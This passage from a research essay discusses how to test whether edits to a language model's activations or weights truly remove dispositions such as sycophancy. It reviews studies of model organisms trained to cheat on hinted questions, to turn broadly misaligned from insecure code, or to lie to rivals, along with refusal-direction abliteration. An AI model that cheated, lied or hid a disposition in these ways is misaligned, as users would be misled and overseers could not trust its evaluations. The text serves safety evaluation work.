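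The method could still be useful for projection edits on model organisms. Researchers would compare the edited organism with the original model and add the difference to the original. If this makes the original more misaligned than adding control directions does, the edit left something behind. A perfectly repaired model would fail Nadaf's reconstitution test but pass this one, because there would be no difference to add.

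### A secret that returns after one training step

Rupa and Andy also tested whether an edited model that keeps a readable trace relearns easily. They trained a four-layer model to recite a secret, then edited its attention weights until the probability of the secret was almost zero. A probe still classified the edited model's vectors with 100% accuracy, and one training step on the secret brought the secret back.

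The perfect probe score is weak evidence in models with one secret, because any classifier can pick out a single sentence. A version with nine secrets, in which the probe was tested on a secret it hadn't been trained on, is more convincing. In that version, a different weight edit cut the probability of recall from 98% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 100%.

The relearning result is harder to interpret. The unedited model took two steps to "recover" a secret it could already recite, so the exact counts mean little. The test also lacked a control model that had never learned the secret, and a small network might learn one sentence quickly even if it had never seen it. Fifty steps of training on other text did not bring the secret back.

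The study concerns a memorised secret rather than a value, and training on the secret supplies all of it again. Training on a few sycophantic replies would supply only examples, so if sycophancy then returned on unrelated topics, this would be stronger evidence that the disposition had survived the edit.

### False alarms and false clearances

A probe can falsely indicate that a disposition remains if it detects the topic instead. Suppose the edited model gives in on 80% of medical questions and 20% of history questions, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic will predict giving in with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, but its AUROC within each topic will be 0.5. An AUROC of 0.80 within each topic, and on new topics, would be evidence that the probe detects the disposition.

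In the cheating post, for example, probes on the prompt predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80–0.90, but scored 0.49–0.52, about chance, on conditions left out of training. They had apparently learned which conditions involve more cheating. The subtracted direction came from the replies, not from these probes.

The opposite error, a false clearance, can come from training a probe on the wrong examples. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to lie about it to a rival. A probe for the true bit, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This doesn't show that the model stopped representing the truth when it lied, because with allies the true bit and the required answer are always the same, and the probe could have learned either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation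 scored 1.000, so the information was there, though the probe may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

A probe score far below chance is a warning that the information may remain, since reversing the probe's answers turns a score of 0.006 into 0.994. In one of Rupa and Andy's edited models, an accuracy of 18.9% looked like erasure, but reversing the answers raised it to 81.1%.

Training a new probe doesn't fix the problem if its training examples have the same flaw. For one system prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's new probe scored 0.080, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had scored perfectly on conversations with allies. Researchers should therefore report results from old and new probes together, and train sycophancy probes on exchanges where the model gave in as well as those where it held firm.

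An edit can also seem to have removed a disposition when the model had none to remove, as with most of the models in *The Pain Axis*. Similarly, a low probe score after the edit is not evidence of removal if the same probe scored no higher on the unedited model.

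## What tests should an edit pass before a disposition is called removed?

Even the best probe tests only part of a claim that a disposition was removed, because the claim also covers how the model behaves in untested situations and after further training. An edit that also damages other values has removed more than the disposition.

Existing benchmarks cover these points separately. The table combines them into one set of tests for the four claims from the first section: the measure reads zero (1), nobody can read the trait (2), the model no longer uses it (3), and it does not come back (4). A "clean model" is one that never had the disposition, such as the original model that researchers modified to make a model organism. The last column shows which requirements already exist and which are new proposals.

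| Test (claim) | What to measure | Control | Failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New measures of behaviour (1) | How often the trait appears on questions that played no part in building the edit | Unedited model; random edit of equal size | The rate exceeds a limit set in advance | Existing |
| Choices and self-reports (1) | What the model does in at least two tasks and, separately, what it says about itself | The same | Its choices still show the trait, whatever it says about itself | Proposal |
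| Traces inside the model (2, 3) | New probes, then the effect of deleting what they find | Clean model with the same edit | Probes score higher than on the clean model, or the extra deletion weakens the trait more than a random one does | Probes existing; edited clean model a proposal |
| New contexts (4) | Role prompts, other languages, prompts like the data that taught the trait, long conversations | Unedited and clean models in the same contexts | The rate exceeds the limit in any context | Long conversations a proposal; the rest existing |
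| Further training (4) | The rate at intervals during ordinary fine-tuning and during training on examples of the trait | Clean model with the same edit and training | The trait returns faster than the clean model learns it | Retraining existing; edited clean model a proposal |
| Side effects | Other values, unrelated decisions, capability | Random edit of equal size | A change larger than the random edit's and larger than a limit set in advance | Measures existing; failure rule a proposal |

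Researchers should fix the edit, its strength and the pass marks before running these tests. Ding, Hu and colleagues do this for steering in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026). They choose one strength per method on separate calibration data, then check whether the method controls the behaviour, preserves capability and still works under altered prompts, with a pass mark for each. For factual knowledge, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the edited model stops answering questions about a concept, keeps similar and unrelated knowledge, writes coherently and resists relearning the concept.

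The same edited model should take all the tests at one setting, because passing one is only weak evidence that it would pass the others. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues showed this for image generators in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). After a weight edit called UCE, only 4.4% of images made from ordinary prompts showed the erased concept, but the figure rose to 71.2% when the researchers searched for an input that would bring it back. With a method called STEREO, the figure after such a search was only 6.3%, but a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

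### Choices as well as self-reports

The easiest way to test for a value is to ask the model about it, but for risk-taking the answer can be badly misleading, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. In one gambling task the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon, at the risk of losing its winnings. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of steering in random directions.

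Directions built from personality descriptions, such as one of a thrill-seeker, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the gambling in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own gambling choices changed the gambling in all 16 combinations and the questionnaire answers only weakly. Directions built from explicit instructions to take risks seemed to affect both. But once the researchers removed surface cues from these directions, mainly cues about choosing large quantities, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained.

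They could also make a model gamble more while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round, by combining a direction that affects gambling with the reverse of one that affects self-reports. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model.

An edit should be tested on the model's choices, because deleting a sycophancy direction built from descriptions of flatterers might change only how the model describes itself. The tests should also cover more than one kind of choice. Directions from the model's choices in one of two gambling tasks kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These experiments added directions instead of deleting them, and they measured single decisions, so they don't show what a projection would do to an agent over a long task.

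For sycophancy, a tester could ask the model whether it would correct a user, then have it grade a weak essay by a hopeful student and decide whether to approve a colleague's faulty code. If the model says it would correct the user but still approves the code, the edit has failed.

### New contexts and long conversations

Small changes to the prompt can undo much of an intervention's effect. Ding and colleagues used a steering vector to reduce hallucination in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model's score for preferring the correct answer rose from 0.59 to 0.78. When they added a role-play instruction to the same questions and kept the steering strength unchanged, the score fell to 0.67.

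Side effects need testing in new contexts too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. They built the interventions with English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often persisted in these languages, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the request. A test of the target behaviour alone would have missed this.

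At least one test context should resemble the training data that produced the trait, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models could pass standard tests and still misbehave in such contexts. Testers can do this easily with a model organism, but for ordinary sycophancy they can only vary the context widely.

An edit should also be tested separately in long conversations. Researchers usually estimate a sycophancy direction from a single objection, but real users repeat themselves, change tactics and get upset. Any concession the model makes also becomes part of the text it reads next. Even if a model had only an independent 1% chance of giving in to each objection, it would give in at least once in 18% of conversations with 20 objections ($1 - 0.99^{20}$).

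A reasonable test would run for 20 turns and count the whole conversation as a failure if the model ever abandons a correct answer without a good reason. Some conversations should include users who correctly dispute the model's answer, to catch a model that also rejects valid corrections.

### Further training

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), is the most direct study of durability. They judge a remedy by how much it reduces misaligned behaviour immediately, how well the reduction survives more training, and how much capability the model keeps. All their remedies are training methods, so the results help in designing a test but are not evidence about whether a projection edit would pass it.

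The researchers built two model organisms. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A senior researcher at MIT has stated the answer is (E)". The cheating rate is the share of questions where the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted answer with it. The second was trained on insecure code and became broadly misaligned, with no particular trigger.

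They compared several remedies:

- Supervised training on good answers. For the cheating model, these were correct solutions to questions that contained a hint.
- Supervised training on recovery, in which the model sees the start of a bad answer followed by a correction.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better ones.
- Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the bad answers less likely.
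- PEARL, their own version of GRPO. Some of its practice answers start partway through a bad answer, so the model learns to recover from many different points.

The table gives cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which originally cheated 26.1% of the time and cheated 70.3% of the time after the training that made it a model organism. The last two columns come from separate experiments.

| Remedy | Immediately | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
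|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | not reported | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The immediate results look similar for the first three remedies and better for PEARL, and all are below the original model's rate. Unrelated training then roughly doubled the rate in each of these cases where the researchers measured it. This result should worry developers most, because nobody was trying to bring the cheating back. However, the same reasoning data raised the rate in Qwen3-4B only from 3.9% to 4.5% after supervised training, and it had almost no harmful effect on the misaligned organism. Testers should therefore use several kinds of ordinary data, including the kind they expect the model to meet.

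Gradient ascent shows why a durability test also needs a capability test. It cut Qwen3-4B's cheating to 0.6%, the lowest rate of all. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had mostly replaced the planted answer with other wrong ones.

The second organism, GPT-OSS-20B, gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time before treatment. The next table shows the results after the researchers treated it and then trained it on insecure code again. Here, GRPO and PEARL both came after a short round of supervised training.

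| Model | Before the insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Organism after supervised training | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Organism after GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Organism after PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

He, Jiang and colleagues call supervised suppression fragile because the rate rises to almost 15%. But the original model learned misalignment faster than any of these treated models relearned it. If a treatment had only hidden the misalignment, one might expect it to return faster than a clean model could learn it.

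The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the treated models had received safety training that the original had not. That training could have made them resistant to bad data without removing the old tendency. A better control would give the original model the same safety training first. For a projection edit, this means applying the same projection to a clean model and training both edited models on the same examples. The edit passes if the edited organism changes no faster than the edited clean model.

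*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) already uses retraining to test a linear projection edit. After the edit, it fine-tunes image generators on examples of a concept to see whether the concept returns. Nadaf's reconstitution test takes less compute because it requires no retraining, but it measures sensitivity to one added direction.

A run-time projection should stay on during retraining, as it would in use. Training can then restore the behaviour only through other directions. After a weight edit, training can also restore the deleted direction itself, so an edit that passes the test in one form may not pass in the other.

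### Side effects on values, decisions and capability

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of safety-related side effects. The benchmark, previously called SteeringControl, uses 18 datasets to measure refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. One of its five methods is a projection of a difference of means at every layer, the edit that most of this work on language models uses.

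For each intervention, they compute how far the other scores move:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after the edit, and $k$ is the number of datasets outside the target. If one score out of five falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is about 9 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight, but it also counts improvements as side effects. Because the changes cannot cancel out, even a random edit would usually score above zero, so the number is hard to interpret without that control.

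Scores for social behaviour and for moral and political judgment changed most, by an average of more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2. Edits that suppressed refusal also tended to make the models more sycophantic. A developer who tested only mathematics and general knowledge would have concluded that these edits were almost harmless.

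In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in a task unrelated to the deleted trait. He compared two models with published versions of the same models whose refusal direction had been projected out of the weights. Each model read the same reports about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and predicted whether each share would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The unedited models never refused the task, so a loss of refusals can't explain any difference between the versions.

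| Change after the edit | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both edited models became more optimistic, as Fafuła had predicted before collecting the data. Of the other two predictions, one concerned very low confidence, which was too rare to measure usefully. The other relied on a list of uncertainty words that Fafuła fixed only after the run, so that result is exploratory. Stated and actual uncertainty again did not change together. The edited Gemma model reported slightly less confidence, but its predictions were as stable as before when it repeated the task.

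The study's largest gap is the lack of a random weight edit, so the optimism may not be specific to the refusal direction. Fafuła also discarded one full run because an outdated prompt template in the edited model's files had garbled its instructions. Anyone comparing an edited model with the original should therefore check that both receive exactly the same text.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that testing only the values whose directions resemble the deleted one doesn't work well. They steered three models along difference-of-means directions and had another model score the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

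Cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best alternative explained 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The researchers' forecast, based on how a change spreads through the layers, correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help choose what to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

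These results come from adding directions, and deleting a direction may have different or smaller effects. For a sycophancy edit, testers should at least measure honesty, kindness, refusal, willingness to accept valid corrections, decisions on an unrelated task, and general capability.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an edited model shows no sycophancy on $n$ independent prompts. If its true rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

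$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an edited model gives no sycophantic answers to 300 test prompts, its true rate of sycophancy could still be as high as about 1%. For a service with a million such conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 sycophantic ones. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

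The formula requires independent prompts, and repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent. For their main test of misalignment, He, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight prompts. Treating the 800 answers as independent would give a limit of about 0.4% after a clean result. But for estimating how many other prompts might cause misalignment, the sample size is eight, and a clean result would still allow up to 31% of similar prompts to cause it. The researchers also ran a second test with 48 new prompts, for which the limit after a clean result would be 6%. PEARL's misalignment rate on these prompts was still only 2.0% after 18,000 examples of insecure code.

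Scores also vary between judges. Three other AI judges rated the misaligned organism after supervised training, and their estimates of its misalignment ranged from 3.75% to 12.05%. An edit could pass a 5% limit with one judge and fail it with another, so testers should choose the judge in advance and check a sample of its ratings by hand.

Detecting side effects also requires large samples. A test needs about 1,100 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, though fewer are usually enough if both models answer the same questions. A small study that finds "no significant side effects" may have had too few questions to detect them. Reporting the largest loss that the data do not rule out is more useful.

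No sample size covers contexts outside the sample. Three thousand trivia questions say very little about how the model marks essays.

### Is the standard too strict?

One might object that no method can meet the fourth claim, because enough bad examples will teach a trait to any model. Even a model retrained from scratch without the data that caused the problem, which is the ideal in unlearning research, would learn the trait this way. The original GPT-OSS-20B had never been trained to be misaligned, but it reached 26.5% after training on enough insecure code.

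This is a good argument against requiring that a trait never return, but it doesn't rule out comparing an edited model with a clean one. A clean model passes that comparison by definition, and the results for the treated models in the misalignment experiment came close to showing that a treated model can pass too.

The objection is stronger for dispositions that arose in ordinary training, because there is no clean model to compare with. Developers could still test the same kind of edit on a model organism, but success there would be only indirect evidence, because a disposition from a short fine-tune may be easier to remove than one that developed throughout training. For an ordinary chatbot, developers can currently claim at most that a specified search found no trace of the disposition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that tests of outputs alone can't establish even that.

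Suppression seems to be enough when the developer controls access and users see only the model's text. It would be wasteful to demand proof of removal from a developer who needs only a less sycophantic product.

A developer who controls access to the model still needs the tests of behaviour, contexts and side effects, because users will write in new languages, make long arguments and assign unusual roles. If the developer trains the next version from the edited weights, that training could bring the trait back, as training on unrelated reasoning data did with cheating. In that case, the developer should repeat the tests after each update and describe the edit as suppression.

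### Which tests for which claim

The tests an edit needs therefore depend on what the developer claims and who can change the model.

| Situation | Behaviour, choices, contexts and side effects | Probes and tests of use | Ordinary further training | Training on examples of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim concerns output only, and the model stays fixed | Required | Optional | Not needed | Not needed |
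| The developer will train the model further | Required | Useful | Required | Optional |
| Customers can fine-tune the model on their own data | Required | Useful | Required | Required |
| The developer releases the weights | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| The developer claims removal, whoever has access | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Before further training, probes can give an early warning with much less compute than a full set of retraining runs. When customers supply the training data, the developer must consider both bad examples and harmless ones, such as chats in which a company's staff always agree with the customer.

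If a developer releases the weights, an edit applied only at run time can't count as removal. An edit written into the weights can count, but recipients can retrain the model for as long as they like. The developer should therefore publish how often the trait appears after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, alongside the same results for a model that never had the trait, where one exists. Recipients can then judge the risk for the amount of fine-tuning they plan to do, whether that is 500 harmless chats or 50,000.
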